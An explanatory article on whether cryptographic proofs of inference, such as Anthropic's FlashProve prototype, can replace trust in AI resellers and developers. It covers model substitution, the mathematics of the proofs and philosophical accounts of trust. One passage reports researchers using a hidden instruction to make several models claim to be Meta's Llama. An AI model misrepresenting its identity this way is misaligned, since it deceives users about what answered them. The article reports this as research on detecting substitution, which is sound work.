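# Whether verifiable computation can replace trust in AI developers and systems

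## What users of AI take on trust, and what a proof offers instead

Verifiable computation is a family of methods that let one party check the result of another's computation with much less work than redoing it. The theory dates from the 1980s, and cryptocurrency developers were among the first to use it widely. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to AI models. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed with a prototype named FlashProve that a company selling access to a model can attach to each reply a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote it. Some people in the field hope that such proofs will let users check AI companies instead of trusting them. How far they can do so depends on what users now take on trust and exactly what a proof establishes.

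### What the buyer of a named model cannot see

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash answers medical exam questions. The researcher buys access from an online reseller, which charges less than Google or sells in countries where Google does not. Nothing in the answers shows which model wrote them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, put a standard set of such questions to the official service and to three popular resellers. The official service got 83.82% right and the resellers about 37%. The team also tried to identify the models behind 24 of the resellers' endpoints (addresses that each answer requests for one named model) by sending prompts designed to bring out the differences between models. Eleven endpoints failed this check. Researchers had used resellers of this kind in 187 academic papers, so the doubt about which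 model answered extends to published results.

The team cautions that answers matching a different model support the suspicion of a swap but do not prove it, that an unstable service can also lower accuracy, and that neither finding shows what the operators intended. These resellers are also in an opaque part of the market, where anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 that the team found.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider's covert use of a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Providers in general have an incentive to do this, because a smaller model costs less to run, as does a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. A provider may also swap models without meaning to cheat, for instance when too many customers want the same model at once.

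Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. Cai and colleagues got several models to pass as Meta's Llama by adding a hidden instruction, although some of them occasionally contradicted it. They also trained software to tell full models from quantized copies by their writing, but it did no better than chance. Other audits do better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes one that asks an endpoint for random numbers or strings, which every model produces with slight biases of its own, and compares the answers with those from a trusted source of the same model. When two models' biases differed enough, the method had an average 85% chance of catching a provider that diverted 30% of requests to the other model, and it wrongly flagged honest providers in under 2% of cases. But the auditor needs a reference it already trusts and many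 queries. The result applies to an endpoint over some period and does not show whether the right model wrote a particular reply.

The same audit could also distinguish between providers of the same model in 14 of 15 pairs, because they stored the numbers at different precision or used different low-level code. Proving anything about a model therefore requires defining it more precisely than by its product name.

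The model's identity is only the most obvious thing the buyer takes on trust. Trust in this broad sense means basing a belief on someone's conduct or competence without having checked it. A buyer who drops the reseller and goes straight to the developer still depends on the developer's account of how it trained and tested the model. Outside evaluators do some of the testing, but Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an evaluator has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company now serves.

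The buyer also takes the model's behaviour on trust, expecting future replies to be as careful as those already seen, even on unfamiliar kinds of question. The buyer cannot see whether the company adds instructions to the prompt, keeps the conversation or returns a stored answer instead of a fresh one. Concern about stored answers helped lead to *NANOZK*, a proof system for language models. Even if the company does nothing wrong, an intruder could alter the text on its way out, a danger that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives as a reason for wanting proofs.

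### How a cryptographic proof works in outline

A provider could sign its replies with a digital signature, which lets anyone confirm that a message came from the holder of a certain secret key. But the signature shows only that some authority vouches for the reply, as the blog post *verifiable ai inference* (2026) explains. It would still be valid if the provider substituted a cheaper model. The post adds that a signature is enough for many purposes, and compares it with the signatures that software publishers put on their code. A proof of computation aims to go further by tying the reply to the computation that produced it.

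Such a proof involves two roles. The prover produces the proof, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. Both words can refer to a party or to the program that the party uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, describes how this works for a chatbot, and in outline the steps are these:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training has set and that determine how the model responds. A commitment is a short public fingerprint that binds its author to one exact set of data without revealing it. It binds because nobody can feasibly find a second set of data with the same fingerprint.
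2. The user sends a prompt. The provider runs the model and returns the reply along with a proof of a precise statement: the weights behind this commitment, run on this prompt, give this reply.
3. The user's verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. It never sees the weights.

Two of the three properties cryptographers ask for are completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts whenever the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure. Soundness means that the verifier has only a negligible probability of accepting a false statement, called the soundness error, whatever the prover does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) includes the usual condition that the guarantee holds under standard cryptographic assumptions, which are that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic attacker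 to solve.

The remaining property is zero knowledge, which means that the proof reveals only that the statement is true. Companies that keep their weights secret care most about this property. Cryptographers define it precisely by imagining a simulator that never sees the weights but has some advantage that real provers lack, such as knowing the verifier's random choices in advance. If nobody can tell the simulator's imitations from real proofs, then a reader learns nothing about the weights from a real proof that they could not have worked out without it.

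Checking a computation can take much less work than redoing it, as an example from Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s shows. Running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C, where each table has *n* rows and *n* columns. Multiplying A by B directly takes about *n*³ multiplications. The verifier instead picks a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones and tests whether A(B*r*) = C*r*, which takes about 3*n*². If C is right, the two sides always agree, so the test is complete. If C has even one wrong entry, they disagree at least half the time. After twenty independent tries, the soundness error, which is the chance that a wrong C passes every test, is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

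The prover has to fix C before the verifier picks *r*, because a prover who knew *r* beforehand could construct a wrong C that passes. Larger schemes enforce this order with commitments, which bind the prover to its data before it learns the random test. Freivalds's test is not zero-knowledge, since the verifier sees all three tables. Hiding them while keeping the check sound requires a much more complex protocol.

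### Proofs that a machine checks line by line

Logicians and software engineers use "proof" in a different sense. Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked logic, that a program or theorem meets its specification, which is the formal statement being proved. For a program that sorts lists, the specification might be that the output always has the same items as the input, in ascending order. A formal proof shows that this holds for every possible list, while testing checks only some of them.

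People write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean. The assistant helps to build the argument, and a small part of it, the kernel, checks whether the argument is valid. Developers keep the kernel small so that the rest of the software can be large or experimental, or even include an AI system that guesses the next step. If the kernel is correct, it should reject any bad guess.

Engineers have used tools like Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, but even experts find the work slow and error-prone, according to *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* by Galois, a company that specialises in such methods. Mathematicians also use these tools to check proofs. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and other mathematicians needed months to check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that the computer scientist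 Jan Bergstra proposed a decade later to formalize the proof, which means rewriting it in a form that a computer can check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort to do this in Lean in 2024.

A cryptographic proof typically concerns one run of a program and leaves a tiny, calculable chance of error, while a formal proof can cover every possible input and leaves no such chance if the proof assistant's kernel and underlying logic are sound. Designers of a cryptographic proof system can use a proof assistant to show that the system's verifier accepts only what it should, as FlashProve's builders did with Lean. A flaw in the proof assistant can then weaken confidence in the cryptographic system too.

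### Three things a proof can be about

Allen and colleagues break an automated decision into a user's intent, a program, an input and an output. Their example is a car that should stop at stop signs. The owner may doubt that the program captures this intent, that it is working on the input the owner has in mind, or that the output came from that program and input. Different proofs address different doubts, so it matters which kind of statement someone has proved.

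A proof can show that someone ran a given program. A chatbot provider proves this when it ties a reply to a commitment. In 2023 the computer scientist Daniel Kang built such a proof for Twitter's post-ranking algorithm, for which the company had published the code but not the weights. In *These researchers are terrified of A.I* (Weiss, 2023), the mathematician Jason Morton, who worked on similar tools, described the aim as proving "that the model that they think is running is the one that's running."

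A proof can also show that a program has a property for all inputs, rather than in one particular run. For example, it can show that a compiler translates every program faithfully, or that a piece of software never reads memory it should not touch.

A proof can also show that an output is correct. The web page *Data Story · AI × Formal Verification* describes the appeal this way: "you don't have to trust the AI—you can check it." If someone claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check by multiplying. A Lean proof lets anyone check a theorem in a similar way, on a larger scale, whether a professor or a language model produced it.

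None of these guarantees implies the others. A provider can prove that it ran the advertised model on a question about a drug dose, and the dose can still be wrong. A reseller can secretly swap the model and still return a valid proof of a theorem. A company can have a fully verified program and run a different one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two of these guarantees when it says that customers have no guarantee that replies are correct, or that the intended model produced them.

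### Who the parties are

The researcher with the medical questions pays one company but depends on several parties, and a proof brings in more.

| Party | What it does |
|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and tests the model, and usually controls the weights |
| Hosting company | Runs the model for customers and acts as prover; it may be the developer, a cloud company or a reseller |
| User | Sends prompts, acts on the replies, and may run a verifier |
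| Auditor | Examines the model, the company or the proof system from outside |
| Regulator | Sets rules and checks that companies keep them |
| Specification writer | Writes the formal statement that the proof is about |
| Author of the verifier | Writes the program that accepts or rejects proofs |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops and hosts models, and led the team that wrote FlashProve's verifiers. The parties also want different things from a proof. The uses Constantin reports include some where customers of routing services could check that they got the model they paid for, evaluators could check that they were testing the model the public uses, and regulators could check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. Proofs also involve people who have no part in an ordinary purchase of AI access, namely those who write the specifications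 and verifiers.

People working on these tools disagreed from early on about how much to expect of them. Daniel Shorr, a founder of the startup Modulus Labs, told Weiss in 2023 that society would come to rely on "the hard bronze of mathematics" as people learned how easy AI systems are to tamper with. Kang said in the same article that the proofs would not solve every problem and that holding AI to account would take several approaches at once.

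The researcher now has a verifier that accepts a proof for every reply, and no longer has to take the reseller's word for which model answered. Has the proof removed trust from the transaction, reduced it, or moved it to the people who wrote the specification and the verifier?

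## What it would mean to replace trust

Whether the proof removed the researcher's trust or moved it depends on what trust is, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most think trusting people means relying on them plus something else. In Richard Holton's account, relying on something means planning on its happening, which a person can do despite doubts. The main proposals for what trust adds to reliance lead to different conclusions about a researcher who buys access to Gemini 2.5 Flash from a reseller and runs a verifier on every reply.

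### Good will, discretion and commitment

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People who trust someone depend on that person's good will towards them, so the person can betray them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, only relied on him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Reliance can also outlast trust. After a poisoning, customers may keep buying food at the local shop because they expect security guards to frighten off the poisoner.

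Trust in Baier's sense also gives the other person some discretion. If a child sent to post a letter finds the mailbox sealed, the parent trusts the child to do something sensible, such as bringing the letter home. Surgeons and plumbers have far more discretion, because the people who rely on them cannot tell them how to fix the problem. Someone with discretion can abuse it and pass off the result as an honest judgment. Baier therefore holds that people who trust are especially exposed to harm they have not yet noticed.

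A reseller that quietly swaps models does this kind of harm. With the verifier in place, a swap leads to a rejected proof, so the researcher no longer depends on the reseller's good will to know which model answered. The reseller still decides whether to keep the researcher's prompts and whom to show them to. The people who wrote the verifier also had discretion over what it checks and how. The researcher may never have thought about them, but Baier allows for unconscious trust. If the researcher is counting only on those people wanting to protect their reputation, Baier would call it reliance rather than trust.

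Critics of Baier object that people often trust strangers without assuming any good will. Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment. On her account, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Hawley's example of a colleague who keeps bringing too much lunch. Someone who relies on the leftovers has no complaint on a day when there are none, but could feel betrayed at going hungry if the two had planned to eat together.

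An account of trust based on commitment fits commerce better than one based on good will. A reseller that lists a model for sale has committed itself to supplying that model, however it feels about its customers. Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups such as companies, but Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, argues that it can be extended to groups by appealing to their commitments.

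But the account oddly implies that the researcher distrusts the reseller. Hawley defined distrust as believing that people have a commitment but not relying on them to meet it, as the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains. The researcher believes that the reseller is committed to supplying Gemini but, because of the verifier, does not rely on it to do so. By this definition, everyone who verifies is distrustful, even someone who routinely checks all suppliers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar difficulty raised by the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. A financier who buys insurance against loan defaults believes that the borrowers are committed to repaying but does not rely on them to repay, yet it seems wrong to say that the financier distrusts them.

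Kelsall avoids part of the problem by defining trust in terms of commitment but not reliance. On this view, trusting people means believing that they would keep their commitment if one relied on them. A researcher who believes this of the reseller and checks anyway still trusts it, but no longer needs to. A proof can therefore remove the need for trust without changing the researcher's opinion of the reseller.

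Karen Jones, another critic of Baier, says that trustworthy people treat being counted on as a reason to act. A program cannot respond to such a reason or make a commitment. On both Jones's and Hawley's accounts, therefore, the researcher can rely on the verifier but can trust only the people responsible for it.

### Trust in objects and confidence in systems

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people can trust objects too. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors have written that the ground betrayed them. To trust X to do P, in this sense, is to have "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept that X will do P and to turn aside doubts about it. Novice climbers who keep testing the rope rely on it but do not yet trust it. Experienced climbers no longer think about the rope, so they can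 concentrate on the climb. Nguyen thinks beings with limited attention have to treat many things this way.

Pöll (2024), in *Engineering the trust machine*, also thinks people can trust technology, and points to the anger they feel when a word processor loses two hours of work. Their vulnerability differs from the kind Baier describes because it comes from malfunction, misuse or bad design, not from a choice the device makes.

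On Nguyen's account, running a verifier on every reply is the opposite of trusting the reseller, because the researcher is questioning each reply. But after a few hundred accepted proofs, the researcher will probably stop thinking about the verifier, as an experienced climber stops thinking about the rope. Nguyen imagines a scientist who studies how memory fails and still never questions her memory of what she had for breakfast. A cryptographer could similarly know a good deal about faulty verifiers and still accept whatever this one reports. Nguyen also observes that climbers deciding whether to trust an old rope care less about its manufacturer's intentions than about what has happened to the rope since. Even if the verifier's developers were conscientious, the researcher's copy may be out of date, or an intruder may have altered it.

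Primavera De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers would call the researcher's state of mind confidence, a term they take from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People who trust see a risk and choose to accept it, while people who have confidence see no risk, because knowledge or experience has made the outcome seem predictable. Admirers often use the word "trustless" for blockchains, which are records of transactions that many computers keep and check without a central authority. The three writers' *Blockchain as a Confidence Machine*, from the Oxford Faculty of Law, argues that blockchains instead produce confidence, by making a system predictable enough that users have less need to trust whoever runs it. That confidence still depends on trust in the programmers and others who maintain the system.

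This fits the researcher well, but confidence is a poor guide to safety because it depends on perceived rather than actual risk. A researcher whose broken verifier accepts everything feels as secure as one whose verifier works, but is less protected than a wary customer with no verifier.

### The replacement argument

Verification is an activity and not an attitude. To verify a claim is to test it against evidence that does not depend on the word of whoever made it. The hope that verification can take over from trust is older than proofs about AI models. The blockchain advocate Andreas Antonopoulos wrote in 2014 of a "shift from trusting people to trusting math", and Shorr's remark about the hard bronze of mathematics expresses a similar hope. Applied to AI, the reasoning behind it needs four premises:

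1. People need to trust someone about a claim only so far as they cannot check it.
2. It is possible to write the claims that matter about an AI system as formal statements.
3. If a verifier accepts a proof, the statement is true.
4. Those who rely on the claim can do the check themselves, or have someone do it for them without taking on new trust.

Therefore proofs can replace trust.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. Each of them could turn out to be false.

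Premise 1 would be false if someone who had checked a claim still needed to trust the claimant about it.

Premise 2 would be false if people relied on a claim about an AI system that nobody could state formally, or whose best formal version could be true while the claim itself was false. "This model gives safe advice about drug doses" is plausibly such a claim. A trivial claim would be a weak counterexample, because the premise covers only claims that matter.

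Premise 3 has to allow for the soundness error, so an accepted proof only makes the statement almost certain. A method of forging proofs would refute the premise, because the forger could use it repeatedly.

Premise 4 would be false if users lacked the skill, time or equipment to run the check and had to take an auditor's word for the result. It would also be false if no proof were available, for instance because producing one cost the provider too much.

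The premises can also hold for one claim and fail for another. For example, a proof might replace trust in a claim about which model wrote a reply, but still leave people to trust the developer's account of how it trained the model.

### Does checking remove the need for trust?

Premise 1 has a good deal of support among philosophers. People who trust others risk being let down, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a guarantee would remove the need for trust. In a later article, which ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust* discusses, Baier argues that an all-knowing and otherwise all-powerful God could not trust, because trust requires limited knowledge and control. De Filippi, Mannan and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain Technology, Trust & Confidence*, find a related idea in the work of the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who sees trust as a way of coping with missing information.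 Teng (2022), in *What does it mean to trust blockchain technology?*, concludes that the need for trust varies with expertise, so someone who fully understands a blockchain's code needs it less than an ordinary user does.

Baier mentions control as well as knowledge, and a proof provides only knowledge. If the verifier rejects a reply, the researcher knows not to use it, but still has no answer from Gemini and may never get a refund. Premise 1 is plausible because it is limited to trust about claims, and checking can protect people from false beliefs even though it cannot make anyone keep a promise.

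A more serious difficulty is that people who check one claim always lean on others that they have not checked. Someone who confirms by hand that 8,051 is 83 times 97 relies on a memory of the multiplication tables, and someone who uses a calculator relies on its manufacturer. The researcher with the verifier relies on much more:

- The program on the laptop is the one its authors published, and it does what they say.
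- The laptop runs it correctly.
- The published commitment really is to the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Nobody has found a way to solve the mathematical problems on which the proof's security rests.

As De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers note, the sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that much of people's everyday confidence rests on trusting expert systems, such as the law and the scientific community, to vouch for things they cannot fully verify themselves.

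The researcher has checked the reseller's claim once they can believe it without relying on the reseller, even if they rely on other people instead. If checking also required checking everything behind the claim, nobody could check anything, and premise 1 would be true but useless. Premise 1 should therefore be that people need to trust a given person about a claim only to the extent that they cannot check it independently of that person.

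The check must be independent, so a verifier written by the reseller itself would not be enough. Anthropic led the writing of FlashProve's verifiers, so a Claude customer who runs one has checked independently of Anthropic only if the customer or another outsider has examined the program.

The revised premise holds despite the problem of unchecked claims, but premise 4 may not, because it requires a check that adds no new trust. The researcher already had to trust the laptop, which could have displayed altered replies before there was any verifier, but must now also trust whoever wrote the verifier.

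Another objection is that some trust concerns good will rather than facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home but secretly follows the car. The follower learns where the driver went, but no longer seems to trust the driver. Baier calls trust a fragile plant that "may not endure inspection of its roots". Morin-Martel (2026) argues in *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude* that trust always conveys respect when it rests on a belief that the other person is trustworthy. A check does not convey that respect, so on this view verification can drive out trust but cannot replace it.

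A defender of the replacement argument can reply that it concerns only trust in the broad, factual sense. Paul Faulkner similarly distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. Predictive trust is relying on people and believing that they will come through. Affective trust adds the expectation that they ought to, and that they will do so for that reason. A patient may well have affective trust in a family doctor. The researcher and an anonymous reseller are unlikely to have more than predictive trust between them, and they lose nothing of value if a verifier replaces it.

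This reply succeeds, but it narrows the conclusion to factual trust. It also leaves a problem for premise 2, because good will has practical effects, especially when something happens that nobody planned for, like the sealed mailbox. A proof covers only the statement that someone thought to write down. How a company will act in a situation that no statement covers is still a question of fact, and the answer affects its users. If nobody can put that answer into a formal statement, premise 2 is false for at least one claim that matters.

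### Removing, moving and reducing trust

The revised premise is about one person and one claim, so the terms for what a proof does to trust should be too. Suppose a user believes a claim because of what another person says. The belief is *safe from* that person if, whatever the person does, they have at most a negligible chance of getting the user to accept the claim when it is false.

- A check *removes* trust in the person if it makes the belief safe from that person and the belief does not come to depend on anyone new.
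- A check *moves* trust if it makes the belief safe from that person only on condition that someone else, on whom the belief did not depend before, has done their work properly.
- A check *reduces* trust if it lowers the probability that the user accepts the claim when it is false.

Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 on paper no longer has to trust whoever announced the result. Trust can also be moved to someone else, as in an example from *Towards trustworthy blockchains* (Teng, 2021). Two teenagers, Alice and Bob, want to trade stamps but do not trust each other, so they trade through Clark, a shop owner with a reputation to keep. Alice then relies on Clark's honesty instead of Bob's.

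Removing or moving trust changes whom the user trusts, while reducing it changes how much is at risk. A check can therefore move trust and reduce it at once, or move it without reducing it, as when Clark turns out to be less honest than Bob. Where nobody can estimate the probabilities, it helps to count how many people would have to fail together for the user to be deceived. Whether a check removes trust or only moves it can also depend on the user. An engineer who can examine every line of the verifier may remove trust, while a customer who simply downloads it has only moved trust to the verifier's author.

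Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reseller swaps the model, and a 2% chance that the verifier has a flaw that would let the swap through. Without the verifier, the researcher has a 10% chance of accepting the wrong model's replies. With it, the researcher trusts the verifier's author instead of the reseller, and accepts the wrong replies only if the reseller cheats and the verifier is flawed. If the two are independent, the chance of that is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%.

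That result assumes that the researcher keeps the same habits. Suppose instead that the researcher used to buy directly from the developer, with a 1% chance of a swap, but now trusts the proofs enough to switch to the cheapest reseller, which cheats whenever it can. The chance of accepting the wrong model's replies is then 2%, twice what it was before the researcher had a verifier.

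## How a provider can prove which model answered

Whether premise 4 of the replacement argument holds depends partly on how much computing it takes to produce and check proofs. By November 2026, checking a proof took seconds on an ordinary processor, but producing one still took dozens of times as much computing as running the model.

### Checking a product with a random question

Freivalds's test, which compares A(B*r*) with C*r*, catches wrong products much more reliably when each entry of the random column *r* can take more values than 0 and 1. Cryptographers usually calculate modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. If the prime is 101, for example, every result is a whole number from 0 to 100.

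Take two small tables, written row by row: A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. Their product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. A dishonest prover claims that it is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The verifier picks *r* = (2, 5) at random and calculates:

1. B*r* = (5×2 + 6×5, 7×2 + 8×5) = (40, 54).
2. A(B*r*) = (1×40 + 2×54, 3×40 + 4×54) = (148, 336), which leaves the remainders (47, 33).
3. C*r* = (19×2 + 22×5, 43×2 + 51×5) = (148, 341), which leaves the remainders (47, 38).

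Since 33 and 38 differ, the verifier rejects the claim. The false 51 is too large by 1, and the test multiplies that error by the second entry of *r*, which is 5, so the results differ by 5. The false claim would pass only if that entry were 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. Two independent tests reduce the chance to 1 in 10,201, and five reduce it to about 1 in 10.5 billion.

The prover gains nothing by putting the error elsewhere or making several errors. For any row of C with a wrong entry, we can hold constant every number in *r* except the one that multiplies that entry. Because 101 is prime, only one of the 101 possible values for the remaining number can cancel the error.

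The check would always miss a false entry of 151 in place of 50, because both leave the same remainder when divided by 101. The prime therefore has to be larger than any number in the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proof systems use primes between 31 and about 256 bits long. With a 64-bit prime, a single check has about a one in ten billion billion chance of missing an error.

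The test saves more work as the tables get larger. Directly multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns each takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million.

### From one product to a whole reply

A chatbot's user cannot run Freivalds's test directly because they have neither the model's weights nor the billions of numbers it computes between prompt and reply. A proof of inference, which shows that someone ran a trained model correctly, works around this limitation in several steps.

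The provider first commits to the weights. One common method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that changes unpredictably if the data change at all. The provider encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, so that altering even one weight alters much of the encoded data. It then hashes each piece of the encoded data, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until one hash remains, which it publishes. Later it can open the commitment at any position by showing that piece and the hashes that connect it to the published one, about 30 for a billion pieces.

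Next, the prover turns the run into equations. Matrix multiplications convert directly because they are already sums of products. Other operations, such as rounding, are awkward to write as arithmetic, so the prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs. The prover then shows that every pair it used is in the table. It must also show it knows intermediate values that satisfy all the equations.

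The sumcheck protocol, which checks a claim about a long sum without adding it up, handles most of this work. The entry that the dishonest prover falsified is a short sum that can serve as an example: 3×6 + 4×8 = 50.

The formula 3 + *x* gives 3 when *x* is 0 and 4 when *x* is 1, and 6 + 2*x* gives 6 and 8. Multiplying the two formulas gives *g*(*x*) = 18 + 12*x* + 2*x*², whose values at 0 and 1 are the two terms of the sum, 18 and 32. An honest prover sends *g*, and the verifier confirms that 18 + 32 = 50.

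A prover who claims 51 has to send a different formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51. Suppose it sends *h*(*x*) = 18 + 13*x* + 2*x*². The verifier confirms that 18 + 33 = 51 and then picks a random *x*, say 10. The false formula gives 348, or 45 modulo 101. The original formulas give (3 + 10) × (6 + 20) = 338, or 35 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different formulas with no power higher than *x*² can agree at no more than two points, so a false formula has at most a 2 in 101 chance of passing.

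The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the sum, because each round replaces one variable with a random number and halves what remains. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only the value of each original formula at one random point. If the formula describes weights, the prover supplies the value and uses the commitment to prove it. If it describes numbers from an earlier layer of the model, the value becomes a claim about that layer, which another sumcheck can test. This chain of claims runs back from the reply to the prompt, which the user has. FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for each inference, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026).

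The proofs described so far require the verifier to ask a fresh random question in every round. A provider would need a separate exchange with the verifier for each reply, and the record would convince nobody else, because an outsider could not tell whether the questions had been random. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed the need for this exchange. The prover computes each question by hashing the statement it is proving and everything it has sent so far. It must fix each message before it can compute the next question, and any change to the message produces an unrelated question. The verifier recomputes the hashes to confirm that the prover used the right questions. If the hash omits part of the statement or an earlier message, the prover can alter that part afterwards. Programmers have left out such parts in real proof systems.

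The Fiat–Shamir method lets a dishonest prover try out false formulas in private. If a false formula passes 2 times in 101, the prover can expect to find one that passes after about fifty attempts. The soundness error must therefore be so small that even a vast number of attempts would almost certainly fail. FlashProve's designers aimed for 128-bit security, which means a forger would need roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts.

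The prover also mixes in random numbers that hide the weights without affecting the checks. The result is a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. FlashProve's proof relies on the hash function BLAKE2, while many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

### What FlashProve can do

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and described it as "intermediate progress". The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights that uses only about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). In many of Maverick's layers, a router sends each token to one of 128 groups of weights, called experts. FlashProve saves work by proving only the calculations that took place and the correctness of the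 router's choices. 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that the proof hides which experts ran but not the model's general design.

Pogorelec reports that the provider needs about 39 minutes to make the commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests. At the speed the team measured, one graphics processor (GPU) would take almost five years to prove that many, so the commitment adds very little to the total time. Each user downloads about 6.5 MB once and then one proof per request.

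Proving a single request of 1,024 tokens takes about 58 seconds on one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. Requests can share part of the work, so a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or just over nine seconds per request. Larger batches add little speed. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second for batches of 24 and 123 for batches of 64, but the project's guide describes batches of 64 as unreliable on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

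Each proof is 18.78 MB, several thousand times the size of the text it concerns. Checking it takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds with only one. If the computer had enough memory, a researcher with a thousand proofs could check 24 at a time, one on each thread. That might take about 15 minutes, compared with nearly five hours if all 24 threads worked on one proof at a time. The researcher would still have to download almost 19 GB.

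The widely reported speed of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first token of the reply. When the team checked every token of the reply, the proofs did not take measurably longer. Counting only those reply tokens, 孙 gives a speed of about 39 tokens a second.

The overhead of proving is much harder to accept than that of checking. The team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Proving 24 requests took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM needed to read the same prompts, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead could be a smaller multiple of the total GPU time for a long reply. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, each proof costs about 0.8 cents. A hospital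 might pay that for a question about a drug dose, but a service with a billion requests a day would spend almost $8 million a day on proofs.

FlashProve also has limits that more money would not remove:

- **Context.** A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, equivalent to a page or two of text. Many everyday uses, such as summarising a report, need far more.
- **Arithmetic.** FlashProve proves a version of Maverick that calculates in whole numbers, which the team made from a public 4-bit copy. Providers normally use floating-point numbers, which round differently. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the two versions can prefer different ones. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept that some honest replies would fail the check.
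- **Sampling.** The main test confirmed that a token was the one the model scored highest. Chatbots usually choose at random among several high-scoring tokens. To prove such a reply, a provider would also have to prove that it had not picked the random numbers to suit itself.
- **Timing.** The provider sends the reply first and proves it afterwards. If an intruder has altered the reply, the user may act on it before the check fails.

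A company that resells access to Gemini cannot prove on its own that Gemini answered a query, because producing a proof requires the model's weights, which Google keeps secret. The reseller can only pass on proofs that Google has made, so a researcher who doubts the reseller still needs Google's cooperation.

### Other proofs of inference

FlashProve is one of several systems that appeared in 2025 and 2026. VerInf, an open-source system, had already produced a proof for Maverick. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a whole generated text at once, instead of proving the growing context again for every new token. The company Attestable has published figures for a proof system it ran on Google's Gemma 4.

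| System | Model tested | Proving speed | Proof | Prover's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 | 18.78 MB, checked in 17 seconds | One H100 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB, checked in 17.7 hours | One DGX Spark, a desktop computer |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 86 tokens per minute | Checked in under 4 seconds | Server without a GPU |
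| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second, one request at a time | About 5 to 8 MB | One H100 |

These figures come from the systems' developers, and Xia and colleagues warn that such results are not directly comparable because the security levels, number formats and input lengths differ. The hardware differs too. 杨 reports that FlashProve is 5,500 times faster than earlier methods, which is about the ratio of VerInf's 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark to FlashProve's nine seconds on an H100. Part of that gain comes from the H100, which is far more powerful than a DGX Spark.

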